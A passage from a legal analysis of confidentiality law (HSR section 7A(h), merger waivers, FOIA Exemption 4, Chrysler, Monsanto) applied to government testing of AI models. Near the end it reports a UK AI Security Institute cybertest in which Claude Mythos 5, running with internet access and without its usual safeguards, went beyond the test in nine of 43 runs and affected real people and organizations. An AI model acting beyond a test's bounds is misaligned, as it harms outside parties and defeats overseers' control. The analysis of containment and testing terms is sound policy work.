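In February 2026, California became the third state to enact a mini-HSR act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morgan Lewis' *California Becomes Latest State to Enact Broad Mini-HSR Act* (2026) notes that the law applies to all industries, unlike the state's older notification laws. Gibson Dunn's *California Adopts Premerger Notification Law* describes confidentiality terms much like Washington's, including secure storage and a protective order for use in court. California will charge companies a filing fee, which Washington and Colorado forbid. Many leading AI developers are based in California, so its attorney general will probably receive many of their merger filings.

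Other states have considered the model act. Mayer Brown's *State Pre-Merger Notification Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed bills in West Virginia, Hawaii and the District of Columbia as introduced on March 2, 2026. Indiana's Senate had passed a version in January, and one chamber in Utah had passed a bill in 2025. Nevada's 2025 bill had not been reintroduced.

### Protective orders and the exception for legal proceedings

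The exception in section 7A(h) for material relevant to a legal proceeding could cover more than an agency's own lawsuit. Commissioner Pertschuk suggested in his 1984 dissent that it allowed the FTC to give filings to states. A state preparing to challenge a merger could argue that the filings might be relevant to its case. The states that sued over Texaco and Getty did not request the filings on this ground, so Judge Oakes did not have to decide whether that argument would have succeeded.

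The FTC came close to accepting a similar argument that year. It had proposed a settlement over a planned joint venture between General Motors and Toyota, and outsiders could comment on it. Chrysler, a competitor of both, asked for documents to help it comment. By three votes to two, the commissioners suggested that section 7A(h) did not itself prevent disclosure, because the settlement process counted as a proceeding, but they refused the request under section 6(f). Oakes noted that this was hard to reconcile with the FTC's position that section 6(f) had nothing to do with merger filings. If the commissioners' reading of the exception is right, a competitor could in principle see a filing without any court case, and other rules would have to protect the company.

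Once a case is in court, protection of confidential material depends mainly on the judge. The agency gives the judge the full complaint and files a public version with the sensitive passages blacked out. The judge's protective order usually lets the companies' outside lawyers and experts see the confidential material, but not their executives and often not their in-house lawyers. These limits are especially important to customers and rivals whose documents the agency has collected. The merging companies' lawyers need to see that evidence to answer it, but an executive who read a competitor's price list would have it in mind when setting prices.

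A protective order protects documents better while the parties exchange evidence before trial than during the trial. American courts presume that the public may see the evidence a judge relies on to decide a case. A company that wants a document sealed has to explain what harm publication would do, and sealing is harder to obtain the more the document matters to the outcome. In the FTC's own administrative trials, a company must show that disclosure would probably cause it a clearly defined, serious injury. Old documents seldom meet that standard.

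### The Whole Foods redactions

Even a good protective order depends on people redacting documents correctly. In 2007 the FTC sued to stop Whole Foods Market from buying Wild Oats Markets, a smaller natural food chain. That August, FTC lawyers electronically filed a brief in which they had covered the confidential passages with black shading but left the words in the file. Anyone who downloaded the brief could copy a shaded passage into another document and read it.

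The Associated Press read the improperly redacted passages in the brief and reported that Whole Foods expected to close 30 or more Wild Oats stores after the purchase. The brief also described how Whole Foods negotiated with suppliers in ways that raised costs for Walmart. The court replaced the file with a properly redacted version, but it could not recall the copies or the news reports.

Later that month, the judge refused to block the merger, and the companies closed it. An appeals court revived the case in 2008, and Whole Foods settled the next year by agreeing to sell 32 stores and the Wild Oats brand. The leak apparently did not affect the result, and the store closures would have become public soon anyway. The leaked account of Whole Foods' dealings with suppliers probably did more lasting harm, because competitors and the suppliers could use it in later negotiations.

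Section 7A(h) would not have prevented the mistake, because it does not tell agencies how to redact filings. A similar mistake with an AI developer's test report could reveal a working method of getting past a model's safeguards. Model weights are less likely to be disclosed this way, because a party to a lawsuit would rarely have reason to attach them to a brief.

### What a congressional committee may do

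Congress has easier access than the states. Two section 6(f) cases from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., show how courts treat congressional requests. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a House subcommittee wanted estimates of natural gas reserves that Ashland had given the FTC. Ashland objected that the estimates were trade secrets, but the court let the FTC hand them over because giving information to Congress did not make it public and Ashland had not shown that the subcommittee would necessarily publish it.

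*Exxon v. FTC* (1978) confirmed that the ban on publishing trade secrets did not apply to Congress. The court said that judges must presume committees will use their powers responsibly and with regard for the rights of those affected. It added that a chamber, committee or subcommittee can compel an agency to produce information, but an individual member cannot. Section 7A(h) draws the same distinction, since its exception for Congress does not mention individual members.

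Neither decision settled whether a committee may publish what it receives, and neither does Section 7A(h). Under that section, filings may not "be made public", but the text does not specify by whom, so a company could argue that the ban still applies once Congress has the filings. The more natural reading is that it binds only the agencies that collect them.

The company would have trouble enforcing the ban against a committee in any case, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from lawsuits and prosecution over their legislative work. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected a senator who had read from the secret Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing and placed them in the record. A member who reads a merger filing aloud at a hearing, or votes to include it in a committee report, would very likely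 be protected too.

The protection has limits. *Gravel* did not protect the senator's arrangement with a private publisher, and in 1979 the Court held that a senator could be liable for statements in newsletters and a press release. In *Doe v. McMillan* (1973), parents sued over a House committee report that named schoolchildren. The Court protected the committee's members and staff, but not necessarily the officials who printed the report and distributed it to the public. These limits might help a company seek compensation after a careless release, but they would not help it keep a document out of a hearing.

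The main restraints on disclosure are Congress's own rules and its members' judgment. A committee can receive documents in a closed session, and House rules forbid their release unless the committee authorizes it. A company can ask the committee to do this, or to have staff read the documents at the agency without taking copies. The committee can refuse, and a majority can vote to publish the documents.

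In July 2020 the House antitrust subcommittee published internal Facebook emails in which Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying Instagram as a way to deal with a potential competitor. The subcommittee had obtained the emails from Facebook itself, so section 7A(h) did not apply, but they were the kind of candid deal papers that companies submit in merger filings. That December, the FTC quoted Zuckerberg's emails when it sued Facebook over the purchase.

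## Sharing with foreign governments: merger waivers and joint AI testing

Unlike Congress, foreign competition authorities cannot obtain premerger filings without the companies' consent, even when they are reviewing the same merger. Section 7A(h) does not mention them, but the reasoning in *Mattox* and *Lieberman* would probably exclude them as it did the states, because they are not among the recipients Congress allowed. The US government takes this position in its note for the OECD, and the agencies do not share anything from a filing with foreign authorities without the company's written waiver.

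### The 1994 Act

Congress later let the agencies share antitrust evidence without consent, but excluded merger filings. The *International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act of 1994* allows the Attorney General and the FTC to give evidence to a foreign authority that is enforcing its own antitrust law, if the two sides have a mutual assistance agreement. The US agencies may also investigate on the foreign authority's behalf, even when the conduct breaks no American law. To allow this sharing, Congress lifted the secrecy rules in the FTC Act and those on the DOJ's civil investigative demands.

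The International Antitrust Enforcement Assistance Act left section 7A(h) in place. The exclusions in 15 U.S.C. 6204 cover evidence "received by the Attorney General or the Commission under section 18a of this title", and section 18a is the HSR Act. They also cover classified information and most grand jury material.

This exclusion means only that the 1994 Act gives no permission to share merger filings. Any prohibition still has to come from section 7A(h). But the exclusion shows that Congress thought about merger filings nine years after the two appeals court rulings and left the agencies' reading alone. That is somewhat better evidence for the reading than Congress's silence in 1980.

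Like section 7A(h), the exclusion depends on how the agency got the document. If Alder, the invented hospital software company, files a pricing study with its merger papers, the 1994 Act does not let the FTC send the study abroad. But an agency could apparently use its other powers to demand a second copy and share that one.

The Act sets strict conditions for the evidence it does cover. Under the agreement, the foreign authority's laws must protect the evidence at least as well as American law does. The authority may use it only to enforce the antitrust laws concerned, unless the US agency agrees in writing to another use that is essential to a significant law enforcement objective. It must return every copy when its case ends. If the evidence leaks, the authority must promptly tell the US agency, which must tell whoever supplied it. The agreement ends if the authority fails to limit the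 harm and prevent another leak.

Even with an agreement, the US agency has to decide each request separately. It must find that the foreign authority can and will keep the evidence secret, and that sharing it is in the American public interest. It must consider, among other factors, whether the foreign state has a "proprietary interest" that could benefit. A government that owns a steelmaker, for example, might learn something useful from a private competitor's files. Courts cannot review these findings, so a company that thinks the agency has trusted the wrong government has little recourse.

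The US note for the OECD identifies only one agreement under the Act by 2013, with Australia. Each request under it must come with a written assurance that the confidentiality laws have not changed significantly. The conditions may have put other governments off, particularly the requirement to offer comparable help in return. The agencies also had less need for such agreements in merger cases, because the Act would not have given them the filings and companies were often willing to sign waivers.

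### The model waiver, term by term

The FTC and DOJ's *Model Waiver of Confidentiality* is a short letter for a company to sign. The agencies published it in September 2013 and updated it in March 2015, along with their *Model Waiver of Confidentiality Frequently Asked Questions* (2015). The merging companies can use it, and so can customers and competitors who have supplied evidence.

The company waives its protection under section 7A(h), the FTC Act, the law on civil investigative demands and other secrecy rules, but only for one named investigation. The waiver covers documents, data, testimony, conversations and settlement proposals, as well as the company's information in the agency's internal analyses. Signing therefore removes the obstacle that kept the FTC's staff memoranda from the states in *Lieberman*.

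Only the foreign authorities named in the waiver letter may receive the information. The company keeps its rights against disclosure to anyone else, so a waiver for the UK's Competition and Markets Authority would not let the FTC send the papers to Japan's competition authority or to another British government department.

Once a foreign authority receives the information, its own secrecy law applies. In the letter, the company says it "understands" that the authority will protect the information consistently with that law. The letter does not require the law to be as strong as section 7A(h), and it contains no promise that the authority will return the papers, though the 1994 Act requires both. The agencies advise companies to find out what protection the foreign law gives, and a company can describe that protection in the separate waiver it usually signs for the foreign authority.

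The US agencies protect information they receive from foreign governments as if they had asked the company for it directly. If the HSR Act does not apply, the FTC relies on its rules for material that companies volunteer in an investigation, and the DOJ can issue a civil investigative demand for the same information so that the confidentiality rules for such demands cover it. If someone makes a FOIA request, the agencies will claim every exemption that applies, and they will notify the company if the requester sues. They return documents on request or destroy them when the investigation closes, with some exceptions.

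The letter also covers legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers. Countries define privilege differently. For example, in the European Commission's competition investigations it does not cover advice from a company's in-house lawyers, so the Commission could lawfully hold an email that the FTC could not have demanded. The US agencies promise not to seek such material from foreign authorities, and ask the company to mark it clearly. If they receive it anyway, they treat it as sent by mistake and do not use it until the claim of privilege is resolved. If the company tells the FTC that it handed over privileged papers by accident, the FTC will not pass copies to the foreign authority, or will ask for the return of any already sent. The parties can leave this part out when the two countries' rules are similar.

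A company that wants narrower terms needs approval from the agency's management. The waiver describes the agency's policy on handling the information, but the agency does not sign it, so the company gives up a statutory protection without getting a contract in return.

### Cooperation without a waiver

Staff can still discuss a merger with their foreign counterparts if the company refuses to grant a waiver. They may share public information and "agency non-public" information, which they normally keep confidential but no statute forbids them to disclose. The FTC and DOJ say agency non-public information includes whether an investigation is open and what staff think about the market, the merger's likely effects and possible remedies.

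Suppose Alder also sells software to British hospitals. Without a waiver, FTC staff could tell their British colleagues that they regard hospital scheduling software as a separate market and are worried about prices, but they could not mention the board memo predicting an 8% increase. The boundary is sometimes unclear, because the agencies say that section 7A(h) covers the fact of a filing but that they may tell a foreign authority about an open investigation. This ambiguity rarely matters when the companies have notified both authorities.

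With a waiver, staff could discuss the memo itself. According to the US note for the OECD, staff mostly use waivers to discuss confidential information that both agencies already have, and only sometimes to exchange documents. Signing is therefore much less risky for the company. If Alder has already sent the memo to London, the waiver mainly lets the two teams talk about it.

Waivers mainly benefit companies by making the authorities less likely to reach conflicting decisions. If the FTC wanted Alder to sell Birch's American business while the British authority wanted it to license Birch's software, Alder would prefer them to settle on one remedy before it started looking for a buyer. As with state waivers, companies may also avoid answering the same questions twice. The FTC encourages everyone involved in an investigation with a foreign authority to consider signing a waiver. The agencies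 promise that a refusal will not prejudice the outcome but say it may affect the timing, so companies with a closing date and expensive financing may feel some pressure to sign.

The agencies' guidance has no figures on how many companies sign waivers. Mondaq's *Global Antitrust Enforcement* reports that the US agencies cooperated substantively with foreign authorities on 37 merger investigations in 2011, but some of that cooperation may have happened without waivers. The agencies designed the model letter for almost all civil cases, which suggests they expected most companies to accept standard terms.

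### Joint tests of AI models

Governments have also shared information about AI models, through voluntary arrangements rather than under a statute. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States created a similar institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2024, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on developing tests and sharing information.

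That month, Politico reported that most leading developers had not given the British institute access to their models before release. London-based Google DeepMind had come closest. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country. Merging companies have the same complaint about separate reviews, which waivers partly address.

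Access soon improved. In June 2024, Anthropic gave the British institute its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before launch, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. The two institutes published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version in November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. By then the American institute had voluntary agreements with both companies. The two teams ran separate but complementary tests and compared their findings, much as merger staff do when both authorities already have the documents. Neither government had to give the other a model, because the developers had given access to both.

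### The dispute over unreleased models in 2026

By 2026, the US government had become more protective of American models. Anthropic offers Mythos, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to approved users. Over the summer, the government banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass its guardrails. The government later restored access, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

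In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organizations but not to the British institute, the first time it had released a model without the institute's tests. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give more partners access. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra that same week, even though OpenAI rated the model's cyber capabilities as "critical", so the US government was apparently not keeping every powerful model from British testers.

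The reason became clearer later that month, when Politico and Bloomberg reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them (recounted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. If so, the US presumably finished testing Astra before the British began.

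This order is defensible because a model unusually good at finding software flaws will find them in American systems too, and the government may want time to fix them before more people have access. But a delay can defeat the purpose of testing before release. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, two days before Politico's report. Any problems that British testers found after that would already have reached customers.

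On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request and that developers could again give the British institute early access. The Straits Times carried Reuters' account of the report as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies had immediately responded to the report.

Two days later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether the new federal framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders could not check because the government had not published the framework, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* had reported in September, a month after officials finished the text. The Telegraph's report gives a practical answer for Britain, but it does not reveal the framework's contents or assure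 any other government. The administration could also make the same request for the next model.

The European Union does not depend entirely on developers' goodwill, because its AI Act lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. Article 78 requires officials to keep what they learn confidential. These powers are less useful before a developer offers a model in Europe. If the US government objected to the Commission seeing a model already on sale there, the developer could not satisfy both by signing a waiver alone.

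### Terms for an AI waiver

In merger review, the US government needs the company's consent to share a filing, but Alder is free to send its own board memo to London. In September 2026, the AI developers had the models and had voluntarily shared earlier ones with Britain, but their own government objected. The developer's consent would therefore not be enough, and the two governments would also have to agree on which models the home government may examine first and how long it may take. The White House wanted to go first to allow time to secure American systems. That reason would justify a time-limited delay, but not an indefinite refusal.

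The agreement would also need a strong restriction on use. A British official who reads Alder's memo can do little with it outside the case, but a government with early access to a powerful model could use it to look for flaws in another country's networks. The model merger waiver names the authority that may receive information but sets no new limits on what that authority does with it. The 1994 Act is a better starting point, because it limits the foreign authority to a stated purpose and requires written consent for any other. An AI version could allow only safety testing and forbid the testers to pass access to intelligence services, the armed forces or the country's own AI companies.

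Such a promise would be hard to enforce. If the model stays on the developer's computers, the developer can check its records to see what the testers asked it to do. But government testers may not want a company to read their questions, especially if they reveal weaknesses in national systems. An independent record that both governments could inspect might be an acceptable compromise.

The 1994 Act's test of whether a foreign state has a proprietary interest would need to be broader for AI. Few governments own a competitor of the company whose merger they are reviewing, but many want a stronger AI industry, and almost all have an interest in better cyber capabilities. A test that covered all these interests would count against nearly every possible partner. A more useful test would be whether the testing body is separate from the parts of the government that would benefit. The British institute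 is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so an agreement would have to name the institute and restrict sharing with the rest of the government.

When a merger investigation ends, the authorities can return or destroy the papers. AI testing has no natural end, because developers keep updating their models and testers want to compare versions. An AI waiver should therefore cover a particular version and expire on a fixed date. If testers were given a copy of the weights, nobody could be sure that they had not kept another after returning it. If testers use the model through the developer's systems, the developer can cut off access when the waiver expires.

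The testers' reports would remain, and they need their own terms. Under the approach in the merger waiver, British law would govern the copies in Britain. The UK's Freedom of Information Act protects commercially sensitive information only when the public interest in withholding it outweighs the interest in releasing it, although separate exemptions cover national security and information given in confidence. A developer might reasonably ask for protection at least equal to what it has at home, as the 1994 Act requires. It might also ask both institutes not to publish a working method of defeating its safeguards until it has fixed the weakness, and not to send that method to a third government without permission.

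Unlike merger filings, an AI model can cause harm while officials are testing it. The British institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had enabled internet access, as it normally did at the time, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published a report on the incident in August and no longer enables internet access by default.

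The incident was a failure of containment, and a secrecy clause would not have prevented it. An AI waiver would have to specify when testers may connect a model to the internet or remove its safeguards, and who must be able to stop a run. The 1994 Act's duty to report leaks would have to cover accidents during testing and require notice to the people affected as well as to the developer. The governments and the developer would also need to agree in advance on who pays for any damage.

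## Trade secrets in government hands without a special statute: Monsanto and Argus Leader

Outside merger review, most companies that give the government business information have no clause like section 7A(h) to protect it. They rely on general law, which protects information depending on what it is and how its owner has treated it. Exemption 4 lets an agency refuse a public request for the information, and the Trade Secrets Act limits what the agency may publish on its own initiative. If the government breaks an explicit promise of secrecy, the Constitution may require it to compensate the owner.

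### Food stamps and the meaning of "confidential"

The leading case on Exemption 4 began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture for the names and addresses of retailers that accepted food stamps and the amount each had redeemed in each of five years. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts, relying at first on a food stamp statute. After an appeals court ruled in 2014 that the statute did not cover the amounts, the department turned to Exemption 4, according to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute*.

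Exemption 4 covers commercial information that is "confidential", a word FOIA does not define. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) defined it in *National Parks* (1974). Information was confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the competitive position of the company that supplied it. In *Critical Mass* (1992), the same court limited this test to information that companies had to provide. Information they volunteered was confidential if they did not customarily publish it.

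The department could not prove substantial competitive harm. At a two-day trial, it called witnesses from three retail chains and a grocers' association, but the judge found their fears speculative. The department did not appeal, so a trade group, the Food Marketing Institute, took over the case and lost the appeal in 2018. The appeals court thought annual totals were too general to reveal much about a store's profit margins, inventory or market share, according to Justia's *Argus Leader Media v. Food Marketing Institute* (2018).

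The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2019. Justice Gorsuch consulted dictionaries from the 1960s and found that "confidential" meant "private" or "secret", with no mention of competitive harm. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) summarizes the new rule that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The retailers met both conditions because they did not publish their figures and the government had long promised to keep the figures private.

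Justice Breyer and two colleagues agreed that *National Parks* had gone too far, but would still have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. Breyer objected that the majority's rule let a business and an agency keep commercial information from the public whenever both wanted to. His objection applies well to AI testing, since the public may want the records to find out whether the reviewer was too friendly with the developer.

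### Whether the government has to promise secrecy

The Court did not decide whether private information stays confidential if the government gives no assurance of privacy. The Department of Justice still advised agencies to consider whether there was an assurance, and to accept implied assurances as well as express ones. An express assurance can appear in a letter, a website notice or a regulation, while a long history of protecting similar records can imply one. If an agency warns companies that it will publish what they send, the information loses its protection when they submit it.

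The idea of an implied assurance comes from a 1993 Supreme Court case about FBI informants, in which the Court let judges infer confidentiality from the circumstances. In an early ruling after *Argus Leader*, a court used this approach in a case brought by the American Small Business League. The Cause of Action Institute warns in *Recent FOIA Exemption 4 Decision Highlights Problems with SCOTUS's Holding* that the approach could bring competitive harm back into the analysis, because a judge might consider the likely harm when deciding whether a company reasonably expected secrecy.

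Federal trial judges in Washington, D.C., have not required a government promise of confidentiality for information submitted voluntarily, because they regard *Critical Mass* as still binding. Judge Amit Mehta took this view in August 2026, in an opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). Tyson Foods had sent the Department of Agriculture documents to support a "climate friendly" label for its Brazen Beef brand. An environmental group requested the documents and argued, late in the case, that the department had never promised to keep them secret. Mehta replied that neither the Supreme Court nor the D.C. Circuit had required such a promise.

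Mehta treated Tyson's submission as voluntary even though the company needed approval for its label. An AI developer that sends a test report to CAISI under a voluntary agreement has at least as strong a claim that its submission is voluntary. If Congress made testing compulsory, the developer could no longer rely on *Critical Mass* and might have to show that the government had assured it of confidentiality. A written promise of confidentiality would therefore matter more in a compulsory program than it does in the current voluntary one.

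### Methods, test results and commercial harm

"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning under FOIA than in ordinary business law. In 1983 the D.C. Circuit defined it as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. The secret must relate directly to production. The DOJ's guide to Exemption 4 cites a 2001 ruling that information about an airbag's features and performance did not qualify, because it did not reveal how the manufacturer made the airbag. Tyson's documents qualified. They described the points in beef production where its suppliers could cut emissions and how Tyson calculated the savings, and Mehta accepted that Tyson could not make the labeled product without them.

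Under this definition, an AI developer's training methods are probably trade secrets, while its test results look more like airbag performance data. Model weights are harder to classify because they are both the product and the means of producing each answer. The classification may not matter much, since Exemption 4 also covers other confidential commercial information. The D.C. Circuit has treated manufacturers' health and safety data and nuclear plant safety reports as commercial, so a developer's safety tests should count as commercial too.

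Exemption 4 may not cover CAISI's own findings. It covers only information "obtained from a person", and a score that government staff produced with their own test does not clearly meet that description. The agency might have to release the score or find another exemption, while still withholding the parts of the report that came from the developer.

Exemption 4 is also subject to FOIA's 2016 foreseeable-harm requirement. In *Seife v. FDA*, a journalist had requested records about the approval of a muscular dystrophy drug. The government argued that losing confidentiality was itself enough harm, which would have made the requirement almost meaningless. The Second Circuit rejected that argument in 2022. According to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm*, the agency must show that release would foreseeably cause the company commercial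 or financial harm, though the harm need not be substantial.

This restores part of what *Argus Leader* removed. In *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, Varadarajan (2024) argues that the Supreme Court's decision made it easier for firms to hide damaging information and welcomes two later appeals court rulings as a way to limit its effect.

The requirement isn't hard to meet when a company can explain what competitors would gain. In the Brazen Beef case, a Tyson executive stated under oath that rivals could copy the program without paying for the research. Although Tyson had since agreed, in a settlement with the same environmental group, to restrict its climate claims for five years, Mehta thought release would harm the company because Tyson could use the work in a later product. An AI developer could make a similar argument about training methods it plans to use again.

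The harm test works poorly for dangerous information that has little commercial value. Suppose Cedar, an invented AI developer, has withdrawn an old model, and CAISI holds Cedar's report on how to make that model help with cyberattacks. Publishing the report might help attackers who have a stolen copy of the model, but it would be hard to show that Cedar would lose any sales. The main harm would be to other people. Under the reasoning in *Seife*, CAISI would need another ground to withhold the report, such as classification.

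### Chrysler's suit to stop a release

In *Argus Leader*, the newspaper's lawyers argued that a victory would not help the grocers, because Exemption 4 only permits withholding and the department could still choose to release the figures. The Court let the case proceed because the government had said it would not release them unless a court ordered it to. A company that cannot rely on its agency to withhold its information needs a law that forbids disclosure.

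Chrysler tried to find one in 1975. As a government contractor, it had to report on the make-up of its workforce and its plans for equal employment. On May 14 the Defense Logistics Agency told Chrysler that outsiders had requested documents about its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware. Chrysler objected nine days later. The following week, the agency replied that it would release the documents in five days. Chrysler sued on the day of the planned release and obtained a temporary order blocking it.

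In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a company cannot use FOIA to block a release, because FOIA only gives courts power to order disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act was more useful to Chrysler because it forbids disclosure "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". It covers a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, confidential statistics, income and losses. In 1979 the penalties were a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both, and loss of the job.

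The Court held that the Trade Secrets Act applies to an agency's official decisions, rejecting the government's argument that it covered only employees who leaked information. The Act goes back to an 1864 law aimed mainly at indiscreet or corrupt tax collectors, but in 1948 Congress combined that law with two others that expressly bound senior officials. An agency head therefore needs legal authority to publish business secrets.

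The Labor Department had a regulation allowing the disclosure of contractors' reports. The Court held that the regulation was not enough to authorize disclosure, because the department could not point to a statute giving it power to publish such information. The department had also adopted the regulation without first asking for public comment. An agency that has this power from Congress and follows the proper procedure can still authorize disclosure by regulation, but section 7A(h) prevents the antitrust agencies from doing so for merger filings.

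FOIA itself also counts as legal authority for disclosure. If information falls outside Exemption 4, FOIA requires its release and the Trade Secrets Act does not prevent it. The Trade Secrets Act therefore adds little protection against a public request, and is most useful when an agency wants to publish information it could lawfully withhold.

Chrysler could not sue under the Trade Secrets Act, because criminal laws rarely give private parties that right. But the Administrative Procedure Act lets a person harmed by an agency's unlawful decision ask a court to set it aside, and a release that violates the Trade Secrets Act is unlawful. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether this release would violate the Act. The Third Circuit's *Chrysler Corp. v. Schlesinger* (1979) confirmed that the judge reviews such a decision on the agency's record, so a company should give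 the agency its evidence when it first objects.

That works only if the company learns about the planned release in time. Since 1987, an executive order has generally required agencies to notify companies, and the Department of Justice wrote a model rule that many agencies follow. The model rule covers information that may fall under Exemption 4, whether or not competitive harm is likely, so it still made sense after *Argus Leader*. Notice and a lawsuit can delay a planned publication but don't help after a leak.

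### Monsanto's pesticide data

The Trade Secrets Act bars federal officials from disclosing trade secrets unless another law authorizes it. Congress can pass such a law after a company has handed over its secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government must then compensate the company.

A company needs a federal registration to sell a pesticide in the United States, and must submit safety data to get one. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data. If the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the data, competitors could use it to develop their own products. Competitors could also benefit without seeing the data, because the EPA could rely on it when considering their applications for similar pesticides. Monsanto sued over both publication and the EPA's use of the data for other applications.

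The Court first held that the data were Monsanto's property if they were trade secrets under Missouri law. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Whether publishing or using the data would be a taking depended mainly on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted them, and Congress had changed the rules twice.

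Before October 22, 1972, the pesticide law did not say what the EPA could do with health and safety data. Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act, but the Court held that the Act was "not a guarantee of confidentiality". It reasoned that companies in an industry that had long attracted public concern and regulation should have realized the government might one day publish their data. The Act offered even less protection against internal use, since an official who consults one company's data while reviewing another's application has not disclosed them.

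From then until September 30, 1978, a company could mark its data as trade secrets. If the EPA agreed with the label, the law barred it from publishing the data or using them for another company's application without consent. The Court called this an "explicit governmental guarantee" on which Monsanto could reasonably rely. If the EPA now broke that guarantee by publishing or using the data, and the statute's arbitration process did not adequately compensate Monsanto, the government would have taken its property.

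After September 1978, the law gave companies notice that the EPA could publish most health and safety data. It also granted them ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients. Other data were protected for 15 years, during which a rival had to offer to pay before relying on them. Monsanto knew these terms and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell its products, so the Court found no taking. A company unwilling to give up its secrets could choose to forgo the American market and sell its pesticide only abroad.

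O'Connor, who dissented in part, thought that publishing the data from before 1972 would also be a taking, but she wanted the trial court to find out more about what Monsanto had expected regarding the EPA's internal use of the data.

The trial judge had forbidden the EPA to apply the new rules, but the Supreme Court overturned that order, even for data covered by the guarantee, because Monsanto could sue for money afterwards. The guarantee entitled Monsanto to the lost market value of its secrets, but Congress could still decide to publish them.

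Section 7A(h) resembles the guarantee of 1972 to 1978. If Congress repealed it and published old merger filings, the companies would have a good argument for compensation, though only for material that was still a trade secret. They would not have that argument for disclosures to Congress or in a court case, because section 7A(h) has always allowed both.

### Applying Monsanto to an AI developer

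Suppose Cedar gives CAISI a description of its training methods under a statute that promises secrecy. Five years later, Congress decides that the public should see such descriptions. Cedar could claim what the secret was worth at that time, which might be little if its rivals had already discovered the same methods. If CAISI instead held the weights of Cedar's best model, the loss could run to billions of dollars. Having to pay that much might discourage Congress from breaking its promise.

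But the Court was discussing publication "duly authorized by law". Theft by a foreign intelligence service is not an act of the US government, and the law does not authorize a leak by a dishonest employee, so Cedar probably could not use *Monsanto* to recover its losses in either case.

If the promise is in a letter from CAISI, Cedar's position is weaker. The Court referred to the absence of "an express promise" before 1972, so a promise outside a statute may count. But a judge might doubt that agency staff could restrict what Congress does later. If the letter was a binding contract, Cedar could also sue for breach. The letter would be more immediately useful under Exemption 4, because it would supply the assurance that *Argus Leader* may require.

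Without a promise of confidentiality, Cedar would still be protected by Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act. But if Congress later authorized publication, Cedar would have little ground for compensation unless it could persuade a court that AI differs from pesticides. It might argue that the federal government had regulated pesticides since 1910, so pesticide makers had much more reason than AI developers to expect regulators to publish their data. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for companies that warn about the dangers of their own products, because they have reason to expect public concern.

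Congress could instead require developers to submit safety data before selling a model and announce from the start that the government will publish the data. *Monsanto* suggests that this would not be a taking if the condition is rationally related to a legitimate purpose. A 2015 Supreme Court case about raisin growers makes this less certain. The Court described the registration in *Monsanto* as a license to sell dangerous chemicals, and held that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. A future court would have to decide whether selling a powerful AI model is more like selling a dangerous chemical or an ordinary product such as raisins.

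*Monsanto* also shows why a developer should ask for a use restriction as well as secrecy. Without one, CAISI could use Cedar's test methods to examine a competitor's model, and the Trade Secrets Act might not prevent it. The 1972 pesticide law protected companies against this kind of use only because Congress wrote the restriction into it.

The 1978 pesticide law may be a useful guide to what an AI law should make public. It opened health and safety results to the public but generally protected manufacturing processes, unless disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. It also barred the EPA from giving the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. A similar AI law could make test results public while protecting training methods and weights. It would also need an exception for results that show attackers how to misuse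 a model, a problem that pesticide data rarely present.

### The citation rule for new secrecy laws

Congress can spare an agency these arguments by passing a statute that qualifies under Exemption 3. According to the Department of Justice, the current text requires the statute to leave the agency no discretion to release the material, set criteria for withholding it, or identify the types of material to withhold. The OPEN FOIA Act also requires later statutes to cite Exemption 3, but this does not affect section 7A(h), which dates from 1976.

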